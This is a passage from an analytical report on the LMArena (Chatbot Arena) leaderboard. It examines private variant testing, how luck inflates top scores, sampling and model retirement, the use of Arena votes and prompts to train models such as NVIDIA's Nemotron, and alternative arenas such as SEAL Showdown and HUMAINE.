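They disagree about the other part of the gain. Arena argues in its note that finding the variant with the highest true score is "part of a benchmark's job". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

Arena has a point if the question is which of two released models its voters prefer. Suppose that company A's variants average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,220. A tests 27 variants and releases the winner, which has a true score of about 1,238 and a published score of about 1,242. B submits one model and gets 1,220. Voters do prefer A's product, so the leaderboard ranks the two correctly. But anyone who takes the ranking as evidence that A builds better models will be misled, because B's typical model is stronger and B could have gained as much by testing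 as many variants. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with the same outcome.

Voters' real preferences also matter more than luck to people who never vote, because choosing the variant that voters prefer changes which model everyone gets, while a lucky score leaves the released model unchanged. If the 27 variants differ mainly in how well they fix code, the public gets a model that is better at fixing code. If they differ mainly in manner, the public gets the manner that Arena's voters like. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which has happened. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, an answer one standard deviation longer was worth about 43 points, so differences in length alone could produce a gain of 38 points.

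*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that luck inflates the top scores in any ranking of noisy results, even without private testing and with only one model per company. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

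In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how much hidden variants should weaken a claimed lead on tests with fixed questions. Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so testing more of them raises the best score by luck less than testing unrelated models would. In their scenarios, 27 related variants called for the same caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where different visitors test each variant with different prompts. Yang and Chen also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to count as evidence even before allowing for hidden variants, which suggests that ordinary sampling error is often the larger problem.

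### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy themselves in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 (+19/−23) and 1052 (+21/−22).

Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlap. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 30 points, so it is what one would expect from identical models. That doesn't refute the researchers, who had designed the test so that any gap would be due to luck, and a developer could have published the higher score. But with margins like these, the higher score from two identical copies would be only about six points above the true value on average.

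They also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Both had been final candidates inside Cohere, each slightly better on different tests. They scored 1097 (+29/−25) and 1059 (+18/−23), with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 34 points, so voters probably did prefer one version, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. Such a gap would be unsurprising if scores varied between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the table, but one pair isn't enough to establish that figure.

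### Who appears and who disappears

The sampling rates come from the same visits to the site. A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. For each developer, Singh and colleagues reported the highest daily rate that any of its models reached.

| Developer | Highest daily rate | Battles observed that day |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 34.2% | 52 of 152 |
| OpenAI | 34.0% | 34 of 100 |
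| xAI | 22.0% | 22 of 100 |
| Meta | 17.9% | 27 of 151 |
| Allen AI | 3.4% | 6 of 175 |
| Reka | 3.3% | 5 of 151 |

These figures exaggerate the usual difference, just as the best score among many variants exaggerates how good a model is. Google had about two dozen models on the site and Reka had one, so Google's highest rate is the largest of many noisy numbers. OpenAI's peak came from GPT-4.5 the day after the date in the model's name, when a new model needs votes. Several of Google's older models appeared in only 4% to 6% of battles on their busiest days. Even so, chance alone can't explain the gap between 3% and 34%. Google's peak came from a private variant called "enigma", so a third of that day's observed battles included a model nobody could use elsewhere.

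Appearing more often doesn't raise a model's score by itself, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on how often a model wins against given opponents, not on its total wins. Willison (2025) suggested otherwise in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, saying that a model that stays longer in the Arena has more chances to win and rise. Frequent appearances do narrow a model's error margin and give its developer more conversations, which can serve as training data.

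They also show that Arena wasn't simply following the pairing rule from its founders' 2024 paper, which picks the pairs of models whose votes would reduce uncertainty most. Singh and colleagues had seen no sign that Arena used the rule. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that it had disclosed this in its policy.

The paper's most quoted figure on retirement is that 205 of 243 public models were "silently deprecated", compared with 47 on the official list. The researchers counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. But their percentages imply that the 205 include models on the official list. About 80% of the 119 proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the 124 open ones met the researchers' definition, which makes 205 altogether. Arena had officially retired about 38 of these, so the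 number that disappeared without notice was nearer 170, still most of the 243. About 87% of the open models disappeared without notice, compared with about half of the proprietary ones.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if voters' requests later change. "The Leaderboard Illusion" illustrates this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind and in only 20% on the other. Halfway through, the mix of tasks shifted, and D either stayed or was retired. Retiring D changed the final order of the other models too, because B kept its early wins over D and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger.

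Few real models reverse places so completely, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it was on Arena. A second simulation has the same limitation. In it, seven models met too few common opponents, and the weaker four were ranked in the wrong order. The researchers warned that retiring many models could split Arena's models into such separate groups, but they didn't show that this had happened.

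### Was private testing open to everyone?

LMArena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as the system had room for, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they developed more. The counts partly support this, since xAI and OpenAI were also large but had only one or two private variants on the text ranking. Meta seems to have made unusually heavy use of an option that others had too.

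The option was of little use to developers who didn't know about it, though. Cohere had submitted models since March 2024 but learned that developers could test multiple private variants only when it asked that November. Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But the researchers had submitted private variants in those months to study the practice, and Cohere had never tested any before then. The nine tests are therefore poor evidence that smaller developers already knew they could do this.

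Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. The passage that Willison (2024) quoted that April allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously, but it doesn't mention running dozens of versions side by side. Arena partly conceded this point in its reply by promising that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants.

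The weakest part of the response was an early post on X, in which Arena said its policy stopped developers from simply reporting their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. This disappointed Willison, since a developer can release whichever variant scored highest. Arena had not even followed the policy for Maverick. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top-ranked model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could then see whether the whole family of models scored well or a single version happened to suit the voters.

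The two sides also argued about how much of the data open models received and whether training on it improves a model's rank. Arena was right that the much-quoted gain of 112% came from ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not from votes on the site.

### The rules by late 2026

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena's current policy adopts one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
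|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no retraction | Arena sends results privately to the developer, who may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No limit except the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such balance; Arena may retire a model that has a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, adjusted for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
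| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list, begun in June 2025 |

Arena also requires at least 20% of battles to be between two publicly available models, so unreleased private variants may appear in up to 80% of battles. It says it reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores.

The main change to scores is a label warning that some are provisional. In April 2025, Arena promised to apply the label if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep it until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule is broader and covers every model first tested under a code name, but it includes no specific number of votes.

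If the old votes still count, new votes only gradually reduce the part of a model's score that came from luck. The best-scoring of 27 identical variants gets about 13 points from luck after 3,000 votes. Adding 2,000 new votes reduces that to about 8, and removing it entirely would require scoring the model on the new votes alone. New votes, however many, don't remove the points that a variant gained because voters truly preferred it.

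Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they fixed the list beforehand, though they note that a declared number alone proves little. Arena's policy doesn't require this. Arena's promises about data have also weakened. In the summer of 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July so that others could reproduce it. In its policy dated 30 April 2026, Arena promises only "portions" of its data, though it still says that anyone can audit the ranking with what it releases.

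## Votes and conversations as training data (2023 to 2026)

A battle produces a prompt, two answers and usually a vote, and a developer can train on any of them. A model can learn from the prompts what Arena's visitors ask about, and from the answers how to write like the models that wrote them. Only the votes show which answers the voters preferred. Any developer can get this data from public datasets, but only those with models on the site also get it from the site's traffic.

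### The public releases

LMSYS released its first data from battles, which Arena's visitors had provided for free, in July 2023, three months after the site opened. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) noted that Meta had spent an estimated $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 models that no one else could get.

| Release | Date | Size | Votes included? |
|---|---|---|---|
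| First battle set | July 2023 | 33,000 conversations | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | September 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | No |
| Second battle set | 2024 | 55,000 battles | Yes |
| Third battle set | By April 2025 | 100,000 battles | Yes |
| Fourth battle set | July 2025 | 140,000 battles | Yes |

The largest release contains the least information about users' preferences. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Nearly half were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default. The researchers argued that the prompts were still valuable, since a developer could have a better model answer them again.

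The first three battle sets contain 188,000 votes in total, close to the figure of about 200,000 that LMArena gave for April 2025. The site had collected a little over three million votes by then, so it had released the conversation text for roughly 6% of them. The public log of 1.8 million battles contains no text, so developers can't train a reward model on it.

The July 2025 set is more useful for training. Each record has the whole conversation, the vote and counts of length and formatting, so a developer can adjust for style before using the votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *Arena 140K*, lists the dataset's licence as CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. Arena later published the full history of its rankings, but that dataset contains only scores.

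### What a developer sees on its own servers

When a company serves its own model, Arena sends the visitor's prompt to the company's servers and displays the answer, so the company can record every prompt its model receives. Cohere recorded its prompts, and Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached it this way between November 2024 and April 2025. Private variants bring a company more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

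A developer whose open model runs on someone else's servers doesn't get this traffic. Under LMSYS's (2024) published policy, such a developer could ask for early access to data on its own model's battles, taken from the 20% of votes that LMSYS planned to share with the public. LMSYS limited the release to reduce the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the particular test instead of the general skill. But a company could still study all the prompts that its own servers had received.

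The company that receives those prompts knows what the visitor asked and what its own model answered, but not what the rival answered or which model won. It may learn slightly more from follow-up questions, because since May 2025 LMArena has sent them to the next pair of models together with an answer from the previous battle. If one answer won, LMArena passes on that one, but it also passes on an answer after a tie or a "both are bad" vote, so the company can't tell whether the answer it receives was a winner. This follows from how the site works and isn't evidence that developers collect such answers.

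Developers depend on Arena for the votes themselves. Arena's 2024 policy offered the developer of an unreleased model that model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. The policy dated 30 April 2026 still offers these developers conversation data but no longer mentions a percentage.

### What the site tells voters

In 2023 visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations. Under Arena's current *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated February 2026, visitors keep ownership of their prompts but grant the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use them, earn money from them and pass the same rights to others. The agreement also allows AI developers to use the content to improve their products, and visitors accept that they have "no expectation of privacy" in what they send.

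Arena's *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 2025, allows the company to share votes as well as prompts with the developers of the models on the site, for use in "evaluating, improving, and developing" products. It says that Arena doesn't necessarily control what the developers do with this data. The company may also record whether a visitor highlights or copies an answer, which could reveal a preference even without a vote.

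Arena's FAQ says in plain language that Arena shares conversations in public datasets and privately with developers, after removing identifying details. The research data also includes prompts from modes where visitors choose the models themselves. Arena therefore discloses that developers may learn from its visitors, but it doesn't tell voters which models their votes have been used for. The FAQ's broad wording could cover anything from a test report to a reward model.

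Arena isn't unusual in this. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on their own users' chats by default. Prompts from Arena probably add little to the data of a company with hundreds of millions of users, but blind comparisons with competitors' answers are harder for such a company to collect from its own product.

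The 2026 terms also forbid automated access and the extraction of model names. Repeating Singh and colleagues' collection of 5,864 battles would now break those terms, so outsiders depend more on what Arena chooses to release.

### Who gets how much

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of Arena data from the number of battles that included its models. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had 29.7% combined. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

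Comparing two companies' share with that of 83 models overstates the imbalance per model, so the table divides each group's share by its number of models.

| Group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average proprietary model received about one and a half times as much data as the average open-weight model. Most of OpenAI's and Google's advantage must therefore have come from having many models on the site, or a few that appeared very often. A company can pool the data from all its models for training, so the concentration of data in a few companies still matters.

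In another way, the percentages understate what a large company could see. They add up to 100% across all developers, so they seem to be shares of the places in battles, and each battle has two places. If the site paired models at random, a company with 20.4% of the places would take part in

1 − (1 − 0.204)² ≈ 37%

of battles and could read the prompts from all of them. Two companies can receive the same prompt, so one company's gain isn't another's loss.

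LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues' paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the dispute is about definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

These are all estimates of access, and they don't show that OpenAI or Google trained on any prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data, because a high rank is valuable, and point out that a company can benefit without training on the prompts directly. It could use the mix of topics to decide how much mathematics or code to put in its training data, or have a model write new examples that resemble Arena's.

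### A test of training on Arena data

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles: 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy was trained on about 166,000 examples (about 1,300 steps of 128), so the 70% version used about 116,000 from Arena.

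They then tested the models on ArenaHard's 500 prompts, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112% gain. On the Arena scale, that would take a model from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. With 500 prompts, the win rate would vary randomly by only about two percentage points either way, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came with the first 30%. The further gain from 30% to 70% is less certain, particularly because each mixture had only one training run.

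It is unclear how far the result applies to Arena's ranking. LMArena objected that no person voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's ranking. But that correlation was found across different models and may not hold for models trained specifically on this kind of prompt. Such a model could learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than Arena's visitors would.

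The model without Arena data lost more than three-quarters of its comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve. A company with good chat data of its own might gain far less. The comparison data belong to Cohere, whose researchers ran the study, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly. But the researchers didn't try to find the best mixture or settings, so a company trying to win could do better.

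The experiment also can't isolate the effect of voters' tastes. The models learned to imitate examples from battles, and some of the gain may have come from imitating stronger models. An earlier test by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the strength of the imitated models matters. They trained Llama 2 7B once on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and once on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. The first version scored 6.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, and the second scored 5.86. Users' votes didn't make up for the open models' weaker answers, although the first version also had more text to learn from.

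The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence for Singh and colleagues' view that the gains don't generalise. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so one wouldn't expect examples of good chat to raise the score much. The score also fell more with 30% Arena data than with 70%, so it didn't decline steadily as the share of Arena data rose. Testing the model on open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check. If it had improved on those as well, it would have learned something more general than how to win on Arena.

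### How often prompts come back

One month's prompts are especially useful as training data if visitors ask the same things the next month. In Cohere's traffic, removing duplicates would have cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Many of those repeats fell within the same month, but 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wording.

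Arena made its own count of how often prompts recur in April 2025. Its *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and concludes that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from a previous day. The other 25% or so resembled an earlier prompt.

The two counts measure different things. Both teams converted prompts to numbers, as LMSYS had done to sort them by topic, but Arena accepted a similarity of 0.7 as a match, while Singh and colleagues required more than 0.95 for a near-duplicate. Arena's looser rule would catch more rewordings, although the teams used different programs, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable. Arena also compared each prompt with everything in the study from previous days, while Singh and colleagues got their 9% by comparing only two neighbouring months.

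How much a developer could gain from repeated prompts depends on the kind of repeat. Arena found that 2.1% of prompts were some version of "hi", from which a developer can learn little. Other repeats came from one person putting the same question to several pairs of models on the same day. Stock test questions, such as the one about "strawberry", are the most useful to a developer because visitors ask them when a new model arrives.

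If 9% of a month's battles used prompts that a developer had trained its model for, and the training raised the model's win rate on them from 50% to 80%, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 52.7%, adding about 19 points to its score. This example overstates the likely gain, though, because Arena removes heavily repeated prompts before it calculates scores. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) also found that duplicates made up about 9% of prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models, and that removing them did not significantly change its win rate.

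Exact repeats are probably the smaller part of the advantage. A developer that knows a quarter of prompts involve code, and has seen thousands of them, can prepare for requests it hasn't seen, such as one for a small web game.

### Models that used the data

The clearest documented uses of Arena's votes in recent models come from the chip company NVIDIA, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it trains its open models. *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* describes an NVIDIA reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The reward model's training data include votes from the 140,000 set, restricted to "commercial-friendly models only", probably because some developers limit the use of their models' answers to train other models.

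NVIDIA also used votes from this source to train its chatbots. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the preference-training data of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which combines a subset of Arena's 140,000-vote set with artificial safety examples and HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that this collection has more than 40,000 samples. Arena's set is larger before filtering, but without the size of the subset, one can't tell whether Arena's voters or HelpSteer3's annotators had more influence.

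Other projects took the prompts and left the votes.

| Model | Material from the site | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote-7B, 2023 | 39,000 conversations chosen by votes | Answers to imitate |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | LMSYS prompts | Questions for other models to answer again |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Part of the 140,000 set | Preference training |
| Qwen3 Nemotron GenRM | Part of the 140,000 set | Training a reward model |
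| Qwen3-8B in *R-Align*, February 2026 | Prompts from an Arena preference set | Practice questions for reinforcement learning |

To train its model for ordinary chat, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen models to write new answers to LMSYS's prompts, much as Zheng and colleagues had suggested in 2023. The model learned to answer visitors' questions the way those three models would. *R-Align* (2026), a research project on reward models, also trained a chatbot on Arena's prompts, using its own reward models to score the answers. Neither use passes on the votes of the people who wrote the prompts.

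### From a vote to a stranger's answer

Votes affect other users through the reward model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes as a proxy for human preference. Nemotron-Cascade 2's reward model compares two answers to a prompt by writing out their strengths and weaknesses, scoring each answer and ranking them. The chatbot produces several answers per prompt, and the reward model compares every pair, so sixteen answers would give 120 comparisons. No voter has seen these comparisons, but the results shape how the chatbot answers everyone.

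This process can make a slight preference much stronger. Suppose that a reward model has learned exactly the preference for length that LMSYS measured in 2024, with a weight of 0.249 and so a 56% win rate for the longer answer. Developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and r is the reward, the best possible chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

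starting probability × e^(r/β)

If a chatbot starts out writing the shorter and the longer answer equally often, then with β at 1 it would learn to choose the longer one 56% of the time, the same share as the voters. With β at 0.1 it would do so 92% of the time, and with β at 0.05 more than 99%. A weak penalty thus lets a narrow majority of voters determine nearly all of the chatbot's choices, and the 44% who chose the shorter answer lose almost all their influence.

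Mixing in other people's judgments weakens the effect. If half of the pairs came from raters who didn't care about length, the learned advantage would fall to roughly 0.125, and the chatbot with β at 0.1 would give the longer answer about 78% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution. A reward model may also learn that length helps in coding questions but not in condolence notes, depending on how many condolence notes the voters asked for.

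Developers can also correct for preferences they don't want to pass on. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts the reward for length and gives a bonus to good, concise answers, mainly to keep the model from producing more and more text. That would counteract much of the voters' preference for long answers. A preference for cheerful openings or for being agreed with would need a separate correction.

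## Expert, occupational and representative alternatives (2024 to 2026)

Developers can correct training data only for the tastes they know about. Another approach is to change the vote by finding different voters, selecting different prompts or asking voters a different question. Arena has mostly changed the selection of prompts. The data company Scale AI, the research-recruitment company Prolific and the French government have built arenas with different voters.

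### Prompts that look like an expert's

In November 2025, LMArena opened a ranking based only on expert prompts. According to its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the AI model DeepSeek V3 reads each prompt without the answers and classifies whether the prompt shows expert reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. Prompts in an older category, hard prompts, must meet six of seven criteria, which include complexity, specificity and domain knowledge. The share of prompts classed as hard rose from about 20% in May 2024 to about a third by late 2025. Roughly 70% of expert prompts also count as hard.

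Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns prompts to 23 occupational fields adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. About 28% of prompts concern software and IT, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences. Eight of the largest fields have their own rankings.

Neither label changes who votes. LMArena acknowledged at launch that its labels would be noisier than the judgment of human experts. One of its sample expert prompts asks the model to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might ask that, but so might a student writing an essay, who would struggle to notice a flawed proof. The site's later descriptions are less careful. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, from December 2025, attributes the prompts to "expert users", and a help page that Arena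 updated in March 2026 attributes them to "expert contributors".

The selection changes the ranking, including at the top. The table compares the expert ranking with one in which LMArena weighted the eight occupational fields equally. The ranks are more comparable than the scores.

| Model | Occupations weighted equally | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st (1450 ±5) | 4th (1465 ±12) |
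| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2nd (1445 ±7) | 2nd (1484 ±17) |
| o3 | 3rd (1441 ±5) | 10th (1444 ±12) |
| GPT-5, high effort | 4th (1440 ±7) | 6th (1461 ±17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 5th (1439 ±11) | 1st (1501 ±26) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6th (1438 ±7) | 28th (1425 ±24) |

Sonnet's first place on expert prompts is uncertain, because its 17-point lead over Opus has a margin of error of about 31 points. Sonnet's 36-point lead over Gemini is larger than its margin of error of about 29 points, so Gemini probably did lose first place.

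A month later, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on the site's general prompts, with 1460 and 1465 points, but on expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440. With that gap, Opus would win about 65% of their battles on expert prompts, not counting ties. xAI had advertised Grok's general score when it launched the model a few weeks earlier.

LMArena also compared samples with equal numbers of votes. The top 30 models were spread over 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 56 overall. The wider gaps show that voters agree more about which models win. That could be because they recognise better answers or because they share a taste for answers that sound knowledgeable.

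In *Who Defines "Best"?*, outside researchers Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the voters more directly. From 135,634 votes in the July 2025 release, they picked out mathematics problems with a definite answer, had two AI judges mark the chatbots' answers, and kept the 2,143 problems on which both judges agreed. In 23% of these, one chatbot was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one only 74% of the time, and the problems they misjudged included tax and discount calculations. AI judges can be wrong too, but this is fairly good evidence that selecting demanding prompts doesn't ensure that voters judge the answers competently.

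Jung and colleagues also found large changes in rank between topics. None of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese developer, rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics. These rankings use win rates without Arena's full adjustment for opponents' strength, but MiniMax-M1's 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics are hard to explain by luck. The researchers built an interface that lets readers weight the topics they care about, and tried it with ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI. It helps a company whose needs differ from Arena's mix of queries, though it still relies on Arena's voters.

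### Trying the result instead of reading it

For coding, Arena also changed what voters judge, by letting them try out the results on WebDev Arena. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the task there as making an appealing application that works as the user intended. People who can't program can judge that, which makes the vote more meaningful than a choice between two blocks of code. But an app can work well for two minutes and still be insecure or hard to maintain. Code Arena, which LMArena introduced in late 2025, extends this testing to models that build whole sites and debug their own work.

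BiomedArena, a partnership with the company DataTecnica, moves further from the general vote. *Arena Evaluation Factory for Biomed*, an investor's summary from Sacra, describes it as combining side-by-side voting with biomedical tests, and mentions work such as reading papers and planning experiments. Who votes matters even more here than in coding, because a visitor without biomedical training can see that a web page is broken but not that a proposed link between a gene and a drug is wrong. The project would correct for this only if people with that training cast the votes.

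### Scale's voters and their résumés

Scale AI launched Showdown, an arena with known voters, in September 2025. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) criticised public leaderboards for relying on hobbyists and collecting little information about them. Showdown's voters are contributors to Scale's Outlier platform. They aren't paid to vote but get free use of models that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month, Gu told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

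On SEAL Showdown, people vote during ordinary use. Someone chatting with one model is occasionally invited to compare its next answer with another model's, and can decline before seeing either. The conversation then continues from the winning answer. This should attract fewer people who come just to test chatbots. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), coding made up 12.4% of prompts, about half its share on Arena, though the two sites used different classifiers. People who had each taken part in fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate.

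Scale AI has demographic data on its voters, but they are not representative. Their median age was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or older, and 88.6% had a degree. About a third were in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Like Arena's voters, they preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before Scale AI adjusted for length, formatting and loading time. After the adjustment, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Gemini fourth.

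Gu reported that the leading models varied by age and region. ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, tied for first with Claude among younger adults, and tied for first with Claude and Gemini among people over 50. Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. However, Showdown treats models as tied when their error margins overlap, and small groups have wide margins. Africa had 8.6% of the users and Oceania 2.1%. Gemini may have tied for first there because Scale had too few votes to separate the models, not because people liked it more.

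In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined a larger dataset of 583,043 prompts from ordinary conversations and 108,176 from battles. They took each person's latest job title from a résumé and had an AI model sort the titles into 12 professions. Problem solving made up 71% of software engineers' prompts. Writing and editing made up 32% of prompts from people in law and policy, an unusually high share.

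Arena's occupational labels could also mislead, because a prompt's topic is a poor guide to its writer's job, at least among Scale's users. In these data, health professionals wrote only 11% of the health prompts, and even for surgery and recovery from it they wrote about 24%. Legal professionals wrote about 17% of the requests for pleadings, motions and briefs.

A prompt's difficulty is a better clue to whether a health professional wrote it, but it isn't enough. An AI classifier rated 61% of health professionals' medical prompts as highly difficult, a much larger share than for other people's. But other people wrote eight times as many medical prompts, so professionals wrote at least half of the highly difficult ones only if no more than about 8% of other people's were highly difficult.

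Gu and colleagues tested whether professions prefer different models by fitting the votes with and without the voter's profession. Including profession improved the fit by much more than chance would, even after they controlled for topic. But the effect on a typical vote was small. If the test used all 108,176 battles, profession raised the average log-probability of the observed vote by about 0.002, where a coin-toss prediction would score −0.69. The control covered only broad topics, so some of the difference could come from professionals asking harder questions rather than judging the same answers differently.

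In 32,535 coding battles, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models considerably higher than other people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better when only Arena's expert prompts were counted. The first method selected people and the second selected prompts, so their agreement makes it more likely that Sonnet 4.5 was better suited to demanding technical work.

Scale sells AI developers data from identifiable contributors, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that voters' identities matter. Asplund notes in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety* that one of those developers, Meta, owns a minority stake in Scale. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, or closely similar data from the previous 60 days. This makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to rank well, but it also prevents outsiders from recalculating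 the scores. Scale may sell similar data once it is older, so the tastes of Showdown's users could influence other chatbots as well.

### A paid sample weighted to the census

Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, went further in controlling who votes. Three of its researchers designed an arena called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. The researchers recruited people to fill 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, which made the sample much more varied than one that accepts whoever turns up.

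HUMAINE differs from public voting leaderboards in both who votes and what they are asked. Participants chose their own subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. An AI model warned those who made little effort, and Prolific removed fewer than 1.6% of them. Each participant then picked an overall winner and compared the models on task performance, communication style, smoothness of the interaction, and trust and safety.

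The statistical model starts with a skill for each chatbot, as Bradley-Terry does, and adds adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. If η is the resulting advantage of model A over model B, then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here ν sets how common ties are. The researchers then average the adjustments using each group's share of the population in census data.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model leads its rival by 40 points among people under 35 and trails by 20 among everyone else. If 80% of voters are under 35, the model leads overall by about 28 points. In a population where only 30% are under 35, it trails by about two. Arena can't correct for this difference because it doesn't know its voters' ages.

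Age mattered most in HUMAINE. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance would change some ranks, particularly among closely matched models, but it should have affected the age rankings less because the age groups were fewer and larger on average than the others.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. Gemini 2.5 Pro led among older people in both countries and overall. Petrova and colleagues estimated a 95.6% chance that it was truly first overall.

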